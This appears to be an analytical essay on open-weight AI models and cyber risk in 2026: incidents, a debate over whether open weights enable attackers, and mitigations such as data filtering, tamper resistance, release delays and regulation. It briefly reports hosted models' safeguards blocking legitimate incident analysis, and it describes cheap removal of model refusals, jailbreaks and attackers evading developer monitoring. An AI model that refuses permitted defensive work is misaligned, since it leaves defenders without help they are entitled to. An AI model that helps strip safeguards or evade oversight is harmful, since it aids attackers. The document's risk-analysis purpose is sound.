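Total damage became a more pressing subject in October 2026, when so many critical flaws and break-ins came to light that people called the month "Black October". The best known were PHP2Shell, two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. They let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) gives their severity as 9.2 out of 10 and reports that a leak led to emergency fixes. Attackers were exploiting them by 23 October, according to Cimpanu's *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group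 inside 40+ shipping companies* (2026). Some targeted Palo Alto Networks security products whose management pages were reachable from the internet, The Hacker News reports in *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026).

GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, disclosed a flaw rated 10, the maximum severity, that had been in its software since 2014. An attacker tried to use it against the Alpine Linux project. The project rebuilt its server and found that upgrading GitLab hadn't been enough, because the flaw remained in the server's copy of the programming language Ruby, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026).

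*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight sets of flaws and incidents from about a week, including Linux vulnerabilities that someone accidentally posted in the wrong group chat. Le Fil IA adds that someone published a version of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models, that contained a password stealer. It also reports that eMudhra, an Indian company that issued certificates for secure websites, had used trivially weak keys, including the number 4.

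Better AI may explain why so many flaws surfaced together, but it is hard to tell which models were responsible. Better tools for searching code could have exposed a flaw that had been in GitLab for 12 years, but those tools could have used closed models. In the eMudhra case, a researcher says Claude broke the keys in a single request, though a person could presumably have guessed the number 4. PHP2Shell leaked to the public, so the attackers who used it afterwards didn't have to discover it. It is speculation, but an open-weight model could have helped them build the attack, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox fixes in Epoch AI's experiment.

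Criminals were breaking into suppliers to reach their customers long before AI models could hack, and some of the month's damage also followed this pattern. Cimpanu describes a ransomware group, n0n, that broke into a company providing computer services to the shipping industry and reached more than 40 port authorities and shipping businesses through that company's network.

The figures for the whole year are easier to interpret than one bad week. By mid-November, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had entered the public record in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck, a security company, credits most of the surge to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, which sounds reassuring until one works out the numbers:

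exploited flaws = recorded flaws × exploited share

This gives about 1,400 exploited flaws for 2026. The same share of fewer than 50,000 flaws in 2025 gives fewer than 700, so a steady share means the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled.

That doesn't mean total harm doubled. The PHP2Shell flaws affect a great many websites but count as only two entries among thousands of flaws in obscure programs. The exploited share may also rise later, because attackers haven't had much time to use flaws published in November, and defenders may take months to notice an attack. A longer public list is partly good news. Attackers keep their discoveries to themselves, so most entries probably come from people trying to get flaws fixed.

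None of these totals separates open-weight models from closed ones. Figures on how long attackers take to exploit each flaw after its disclosure would be more useful. If GLM-5.3 made a substantial difference, that time should have shortened after late August, but researchers would still have to account for other strong models released around the same time.

### Lambert's case for calm

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits an argument Lambert made on 6 October, about two weeks before the worst of Black October. Lambert had compared the warnings about Claude Mythos with what happened after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which has similar hacking ability. More than a month after that release, there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert concluded that even releasing Mythos's weights in April would have been more or less fine, with more incidents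 but no sudden jump in risk.

Lambert judges the warnings by what people actually predicted, citing the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Lambert also points out that a working exploit, such as GLM-5.3's for Firefox, is only one step in an attack. In June, Lambert (2026) had acknowledged open-weight models' abilities, calling GLM-5.2 a major advance in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*.

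How much a quiet month or two should reassure anyone depends on how soon the disaster was supposed to arrive. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that GLM-5.3 will eventually cause one. Let *q* be the chance that it would be visible within two months, if it is coming at all. After two quiet months, the probability becomes:

0.5 × (1 − *q*) ÷ (0.5 × (1 − *q*) + 0.5)

If *q* is 80%, the probability falls to about 17%. If *q* is 20%, because criminals need time to build tools and find victims, the probability falls to about 44%. Lambert's evidence therefore counts heavily against a prediction of immediate chaos but only slightly against a slower rise in attacks.

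On 30 October, Lambert still largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it and acknowledged not being a cybersecurity expert. Lambert wrote that "fine" understates what is coming for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period. Software companies will have to change how they work, at considerable expense. The disruption had mostly affected organisations that run large digital products, but Lambert warned that this could change. Lambert draws the important line between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing.

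Lambert also mentions reports that hackers may have stolen billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but gives them limited weight because that industry has a long history of thefts. That is fair for a single incident, but anyone who explained away every large loss this way would miss a gradual increase.

### Saxe's case for alarm

Joshua Saxe made nearly the opposite argument in June, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Attackers could already use fake accounts and jailbreaks to get help from closed models, but the developer kept logs. If it later discovered the misuse, those logs could reveal the attackers' methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk of exposure had discouraged many attackers from using AI agents. GLM-5.2 removed that risk, because a group could run a capable agent privately on eight high-end chips and train it to stop refusing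 requests.

Saxe expected criminals to sell access to such models, along with the software for running them, much as they already sell stolen passwords. They would supervise teams of agents that break into networks, write their own malware and look for unknown flaws. Fine-tuned models would also run long romance and investment scams with little human help. Saxe thought automated attacks on this scale would probably begin in 2026. Chris Lehane of OpenAI also expects sustained automated campaigns, and OpenAI warns in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that attackers may adopt "autonomous offensive agent collectives", or groups of cooperating agents. OpenAI sells closed models, so it benefits commercially when people worry about open ones, but it also has unusually direct experience of what such agents can do.

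Part of Saxe's forecast has come true, though in a different form. *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) links to two companies that serve open-weight models with their refusals removed. These companies operate openly and can keep records of their customers, so they don't give attackers the privacy that worried Saxe. Storm-0940's campaign resembles the automated attacks Saxe described, but unless we know which model the group used, we can't tell whether open weights made the campaign possible.

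Saxe may also have overestimated how much logging deters attackers. Criminals and a state-sponsored group kept using Claude despite Anthropic's monitoring, sometimes through stolen accounts. The most careful attackers may have avoided monitored models and now use private ones that nobody else can see. That would fit Saxe's argument, but it would also fit if those attackers still don't use AI much.

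Lambert and Saxe could both be right. A large increase in ransomware and fraud would fit Saxe's prediction without causing the breakdown that Lambert doubts. Widespread failures of hospitals, power or water would count strongly against Lambert. If 2027 passes with little growth in automated attacks, Saxe's view will look much weaker.

### How defenders have used open weights

In July, Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the intruder's actions by sending the logs to leading models through commercial services. The developers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

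The investigators then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own computers and used it to help reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. The attack data, including the credentials in it, stayed inside the company. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets, but found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts.

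Fortune (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 also helped detect the attack. Hugging Face's account credits detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, but doesn't name the model. It mentions GLM-5.2 only as a model used in the analysis afterwards.

In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms software security. Other defenders have the same complaint. SC Media quotes Krell, a security practitioner at Suzu Labs, who still uses Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis.

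The case for open weights here is good but not conclusive. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders. If Hugging Face had joined before the attack, it might have been able to use a closed model for the analysis, although it would have had to send the data to OpenAI. Hugging Face says the episode isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to prepare for an emergency by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. A small company might be able to afford the server but have nobody who knows how to set it up.

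Defenders can also use these models to find flaws before an attack. Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities, alongside the model, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED article reposted by ChinaTechNews. GLM-5.3 has already contributed to at least one important repair. It found a previously unknown Firefox flaw while building an attack, and Epoch AI's researchers reported the flaw.

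### The head start and the repair backlog

Anthropic tried to give defenders an advantage with Project Glasswing, which let trusted organisations use Mythos Preview from April, nearly five months before GLM-5.3's weights became public. Fasano and colleagues write that the project helped defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in that time.

Finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws.

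The true share could be higher if some maintainers made repairs that the ledger doesn't record. Many reports may also have been too recent for anyone to have acted on them. Even so, if those 217 repairs took seven months, the other 4,866 would take about 13 years at the same rate.

An unrepaired flaw becomes dangerous when an attacker finds it too. Nobody knows how often GLM-5.3 would rediscover a flaw that Mythos had found. If it could find one in ten, anyone who can run it could find about 490 of the flaws in the backlog. Repairing the flaws also carries some risk, because each public fix opens a patch gap, the period when attackers can learn about the flaw from the fix but some users haven't installed it.

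Saxe thinks restricting access to Mythos was a mistake, partly because it kept the model from companies that could have built better defensive products. In June, Saxe argued that defenders were fixing discovered flaws far faster than attackers were exploiting new ones. The backlog of unfixed flaws is consistent with that because attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, but it suggests that wider access to models for finding flaws would not be enough. If a project receives 100 valid reports a month and its volunteers can handle 40, the backlog grows by 60 a month. Models can help write the fixes, but someone who knows the program still has to check that each one works and doesn't break anything else.

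## Measures that could raise the cost of misuse

No known measure makes published weights expensive to misuse. Stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards costs $1,200 to $4,400, or nothing for someone who downloads a modified copy, so a measure helps only if it raises that cost substantially or leaves the attacker with a less capable model. Leaving dangerous material out of training has worked best in experiments, but mostly for biology. When Moonshot tried it for hacking, its Kimi K3.1 Pro model still solved 81% of a set of exploit-building tasks, compared with 90.5% without the filtering. Delaying a release gives defenders a little time. Laws that apply only above a set amount of training computation don't cover cheap fine-tuning, which uses about a million times less than their thresholds.

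### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If a developer filters a subject out of the training text, an attacker can't get that knowledge from the model just by removing its refusals and has to train the model on the subject.

Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea in their 2025 paper "Deep Ignorance". They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models knew much less about that subject and did about as well as the others on unrelated tests. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, the filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That was over ten times better than earlier defences, which developers add after pretraining.

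Even so, the computing for such an attack is cheap. The formula used for pretraining gives this estimate:

1. 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.
2. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need 8.6 hours.
3. At $2 an hour, that costs about $17.

For a model with GLM-5.3's 40 billion active parameters, the same amount of training would cost about $100. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) likewise estimates that thousands of training steps might cost an attacker only tens of dollars. Real training jobs cost more than the formula suggests, but probably not enough to stop a determined group.

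Attackers may find it harder to gather the training text than to get the chips. Three hundred million tokens is roughly the length of 2,400 novels, and someone has to know which biology papers to include. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much this would hinder attackers.

Filtering is also cheap for the developer. O'Brien's team used less than 1% as much computation to filter the data as to train the model. At that ratio, filtering for a pretraining run of GLM-5's size would cost under $95,000. But their filter also threw out many harmless documents. Mistakes can be expensive, because a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run.

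A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien's team found that their models could answer questions about biological threats when given a relevant textbook or paper. An attacker could therefore connect the model to a search tool, though a model that doesn't know the subject may be worse at finding the right documents. Nobody seems to have tested that properly in large models.

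Results also vary between developers. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering training data had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss. They suspect the filter's details matter a great deal, but developers often don't publish how much data they removed.

### Why filtering is harder for hacking

A model trained on little virology can still write software, translate contracts and answer most questions. Removing the knowledge needed for hacking would reduce its usefulness more, because programmers need much of the same knowledge. For example, someone who understands how a program can write past the end of its memory can fix the error or exploit it. Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering, and they leave open whether it can separate attack skills from defence skills. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*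 gives coding as an example of the conflict between safety and usefulness.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October 2026, is the best test so far of removing security material from training. According to the company's account, summarised by Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model got better at hacking as post-training continued. It traced this to security material in the mid-training data (a stage between pretraining and post-training) and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public version, it removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

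Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
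|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also open-weight | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

Filtering reduced the score's gain over Kimi K3 from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7, a reduction of only about a sixth. The model seems to have acquired most of its new hacking skill from general programming training.

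The effect on an attacker's costs is small. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, these scores would imply a success rate per attempt of 54% for the unfiltered model and 43% for the released one. At $16.57 per attempt, the price of GLM-5.3's attempts on ExploitBench, the average cost of a working exploit would rise from about $30 to $39. This probably understates the effect on the hardest tasks, where more attempts may not help. The released model failed 19% of the tasks, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5%.

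This test doesn't show how much a more thorough filter could achieve. O'Brien's team filtered the pretraining text, but Moonshot didn't, since K3.1 Pro has the same base model as Kimi K3. Filtering the pretraining text might remove more hacking skill, but it might also make the model worse at programming, and a developer would have to risk an expensive pretraining run to find out.

An attacker could also try to restore the skill. Yang and colleagues used publicly known flaws and probably tens of thousands of dollars of computing to raise another open-weight model's score on a different hacking test by 28.5 points. Few attackers would bother in this case, because DeepSeek V4.1-Flash already scored higher on Moonshot's test and was free to download.

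Moonshot defends the release by saying that it doesn't want open weights to extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that some closed models released at least three months earlier are still better at it. It adds that the model helps defenders, who can use it to check old, rarely examined code for flaws. Maier takes the argument seriously but points out that outsiders can't check a comparison on Moonshot's private test. The comparison with closed models is also too generous if attackers can't easily misuse those models. A comparison with DeepSeek's open model supports Moonshot better, at least on this test.

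### Training weights to resist modification

Some researchers try to train a model so that later fine-tuning can't easily restore a dangerous skill. Unlike pretraining filters, this method can start from a finished model. If it worked well, a developer could train on all the useful data and then make the dangerous skill hard to recover.

Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published an early method for making a model's safeguards resist fine-tuning in 2024. They repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model, then adjusted the original weights to make the simulated attack less effective. They also trained the model to keep its ordinary skills. They tested the method on questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, and thousands in some tests.

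Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined such claims and found that small changes in how they ran a test could turn an apparent success into a failure. A defence that resisted one kind of modification could also fail against another. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Because an attacker needs only one attack that works, a developer can't establish that a model is safe by showing that ten chosen attacks fail.

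By March 2026, the results had not improved much. Casper and colleagues write that hostile fine-tuning can still undo leading defences within dozens of steps. Developers of new defences often report far better figures, but independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* describes studies in which fewer than 100 examples reversed an attempt to make a model forget something.

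The table converts these figures into computing costs for a model with GLM-5.3's 40 billion active parameters. It assumes 1,000 tokens per example and 30,000 tokens per step, the average in O'Brien's longest test.

| How long the defence lasts | Tokens of further training | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples | 100,000 | 3 cents |
| 500 steps | 15 million | $5 |
| 10,000 steps | 300 million | $100 |
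| Long enough to cost $1 million | 3 trillion | $1 million |

A defence would have to withstand more than a tenth as much training as GLM-5 received in pretraining to add $1 million to an attacker's costs. An attacker who did that much training would be close to teaching the model the subject from scratch. Even if every cost figure were multiplied by 100 to allow for failed runs and inefficient use of chips, getting past the 500-step defence would cost $500.

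Casper and colleagues suggest improvements such as starting this training during pretraining and simulating a wider range of attacks. They also think that methods applied after pretraining may be unable to deeply remove some kinds of knowledge. They argue that the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome, because enough of it can undo any safeguard.

Resistance to fine-tuning would also do little against an attacker who never changes the weights. If a defence protects only the model's refusals, a cleverly worded request may still get past them, as Fasano and colleagues showed with GLM-5.3. To stop such requests, a defence has to remove the relevant knowledge from the model or make it inaccessible.

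### Testing before release

A developer can fine-tune its own model for misuse before deciding whether to publish it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Without this test, a model can appear safe because it refuses harmful requests, even though anyone can remove those refusals.

The test shows what an attacker could get for a given amount of money, though it doesn't make misuse more expensive. A basic version is affordable. Anthropic's modification of GLM-5.3 took about $4,400 of computing, and a developer would also have to repeat its hacking tests on the modified model. Imitating an attacker with a budget of $1 million, as OpenAI tried to do, would cost about a tenth as much as pretraining a model of GLM-5.3's size.

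Outside testers can help if they have enough time. UK AISI and CAISI had at most 11 days with Kimi K3 between its launch and the date Moonshot had set for publishing the weights. That was long enough to run a cyber range and ExploitBench, but probably too short for a serious attempt to make the model more dangerous.

### Z.ai's delay and licence

Z.ai planned to wait two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai first gave access to selected partners. It also screened for risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

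Some of these protections had little value once the weights were public. Z.ai planned to offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users, but it can enforce that limit only on its own service. Axios reports that the company acknowledged it couldn't control how people modified or used the published model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. They can enforce that requirement as long as they keep the weights private.

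Z.ai also waited only 11 days after the announcement to release the weights, on 25 August, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the Italian technology site Noze. At the pace recorded in Anthropic's ledger, where maintainers fixed 217 flaws in roughly seven months, they would have fixed about 11 in that time. Z.ai's own ledger listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Maintainers can fix the worst flaws faster, and Z.ai may have reported some before the launch, but 11 days is still very little time to work through so many.

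A longer period of restricted access would help more, as long as defenders used it to fix vulnerabilities as well as find them. It would also be riskier for the developer. If a company held its model back for six months, a rival could publish an equally capable one in the meantime, which would draw away the company's users and remove most of the benefit of waiting.

GLM-5.3's licence lets people use, modify and sell the model much as they like, with one exception. Under a new security clause, a company with over $10 billion in revenue in any 12-month period must pass a security review by Z.ai before selling access to the model as a service. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which had almost five times as many downloads by 2 September, has a standard licence without this clause.

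Criminals can ignore a licence, so the clause does not directly raise their costs. It could make the largest hosting companies monitor their customers better, but smaller hosts face no review. When Epoch AI attacked Firefox with GLM-5.3, none of the companies hosting the model intervened. Requiring every host to know its customers and watch for attacks would cover more of the people who misuse these models, though not those who run them on rented chips or their own.

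### Partial access and traceable weights

Developers could also release only part of a model. In one approach, most of the model runs on the user's machine and the rest stays on the developer's server, so the developer could deny access to an attacker. This slows the model down, because the two machines have to communicate constantly. Casper and colleagues also note that attackers can reconstruct small hidden parts of small models, and that researchers don't yet know how well reconstruction would work on large ones.

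Encryption might let people hold a model's weights without being able to read or change them, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, roughly ten thousand times smaller than GLM-5.3. Developers could also tie a model to secure hardware, but people without that hardware couldn't run it. Neither option gives users the freedom that makes open weights useful, so both would work best as temporary stages before a full release.

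Marking the weights could raise an attacker's risk of being caught. Some marks remain in the weights, so police who seized an attacker's server could work out which model it held and perhaps where the copy came from. But investigators who have only the victim's records may find no mark, and knowing which model was used doesn't reveal who used it.

### Laws triggered by training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights from theft. Regulators can also apply these duties to a model below this threshold because of its capabilities.

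The threshold is close to the amount of computation used to train the leading open-weight models. Pretraining took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations for GLM-5 and about 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both just below the threshold. Post-training also counts, so it may have pushed either model over. Kimi K3 would be above the threshold, at about 2 × 10²⁵, if Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. These models differ much less in hacking ability than their positions above or below the threshold might suggest.

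A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training becomes more efficient. Moonshot claimed a 2.5-fold improvement in efficiency in a year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could be matched a year later with only 4 × 10²⁴. In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) proposes letting regulators adjust the rules according to what a model can do, such as reliably building exploits for critical flaws.

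People who modify a model face a separate test. Under guidance that the European Commission published in July 2025, a modifier takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. For a small fine-tuning job on GLM-5.3, the comparison looks like this:

1. A third of 6.8 × 10²⁴ is about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
2. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens takes 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.
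3. The threshold is therefore about 950,000 times higher than the job.

Larger jobs also fall far below the threshold. Anthropic's 2,200 chip-hours would be about 3.2 × 10²¹ operations at the chip speed used here, roughly 1/700 of the threshold. Reaching it would cost around $3.2 million in computing, more than three times the minimum budget OpenAI assumed for its well-funded attacker.

The one-third rule spares a hospital or small business from a large developer's paperwork when it adapts a model to its own records. A threshold low enough to cover a $1,200 modification would also cover many harmless ones, and criminals would be the least likely to register. Regulating what people publish would make more sense, for example by requiring hosting sites to remove copies modified to assist with attacks. Removal would mainly stop casual users, because thousands of models with disabled safeguards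 are already online, and Casper and colleagues note that hosting sites struggle to find those that break their rules.

The Act also exempts free and open-source models from many duties unless they pose systemic risk, but De Gregorio argues that the meaning of "free and open-source" is unclear. A strict definition would deny the exemption to most open-weight models because their developers don't publish their training data, while a loose one could let dangerous models avoid scrutiny. GLM-5.3's security clause would count against it under a strict definition, so a developer could lose the exemption partly for trying to add a safeguard.

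De Gregorio also thinks it is technically infeasible to require developers to prevent modification after release. The experiments on tamper resistance support that view. A law can require a developer to test a model, delay its release or keep it private, but developers couldn't comply with a requirement to prevent modification, because nobody knows how to build that defence.

### American policy and the argument over restriction

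In a July 2024 report, NTIA recommended that the US government monitor open-weight models and prepare to act if the evidence changed, but not restrict them yet. In the report's *Public Safety* chapter, the agency thought that modifying a released model might be more practical than getting around a closed model's safeguards, but it found the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear. Attackers had been getting better tools for years, so new models might only continue that trend, and many hackers might not bother to change their methods.

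That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, when no open-weight model could build a working browser attack from a security fix. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan went further and encouraged companies to publish open-weight models. In August 2026, however, Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them. Forkast gives 1 August as the deadline for a White House framework under Executive Order 14409. Even so, Hugging Face, an American company, continued to distribute GLM-5.3 to anyone.

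The main argument for restriction is that nobody can undo a release. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the British institute's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted in August that open-weight models with leading hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* counters that the alarm may exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench. That argument is now weaker, because GLM-5.3 did achieve it on seven of the 41 flaws in the Japanese tests. Another argument for restriction is that the technical measures are weak, so the decision whether to publish is the developer's last reliable control.

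Opponents of restriction point out that it affects defenders too. NTIA argued that security teams need lawful access to models like those their attackers use, to imitate attacks and to analyse sensitive data without sending it to another company. The clearest example is Hugging Face, which had to use an open-weight model to investigate its own break-in. The Stack's *For Z.ai's GLM-5.3, post-training is all you need* attributes Hugging Face's trouble using the newest Claude models to government restrictions on AI for cybersecurity, but Hugging Face blamed the developers' safeguards.

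The effect of a restriction depends on what other developers do. If one company withholds a model and another publishes an equally capable one three months later, the restriction delays attackers by three months. That delay could be worthwhile if defenders use it to repair important software. But a rule that applied only to American developers would currently delay attackers very little, because the open-weight models that do best on hacking tests come from Chinese companies.

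National rules can reach those companies to some extent. De Gregorio explains that the EU's AI Act applies to any model made available in the EU, including on Hugging Face, so being based in Beijing doesn't exempt Z.ai. Enforcement is harder. European regulators could threaten a developer's sales in Europe or order hosts there to remove a model, but they couldn't retrieve downloaded copies or stop people from sharing them.

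Chip export controls can limit pretraining, the one stage that needs thousands of chips. Constantin reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. The controls may slow Chinese developers, but they can't affect someone who modifies a finished model with a few dozen rented chips. They will also have less effect as developers move to Chinese hardware. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 with instructions for running it on Huawei's Ascend chips, though running a model is much less demanding than training one.

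Chinese developers may also respond to pressure from customers and governments abroad. Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's filtering were both voluntary. Both companies want Western developers to use their models, which may have influenced these decisions, though that is only a guess. If it did, governments might achieve more by asking every developer to take the same modest steps than by banning releases that they can't prevent abroad. Those steps could include testing a maliciously fine-tuned version and giving defenders a few months of access.
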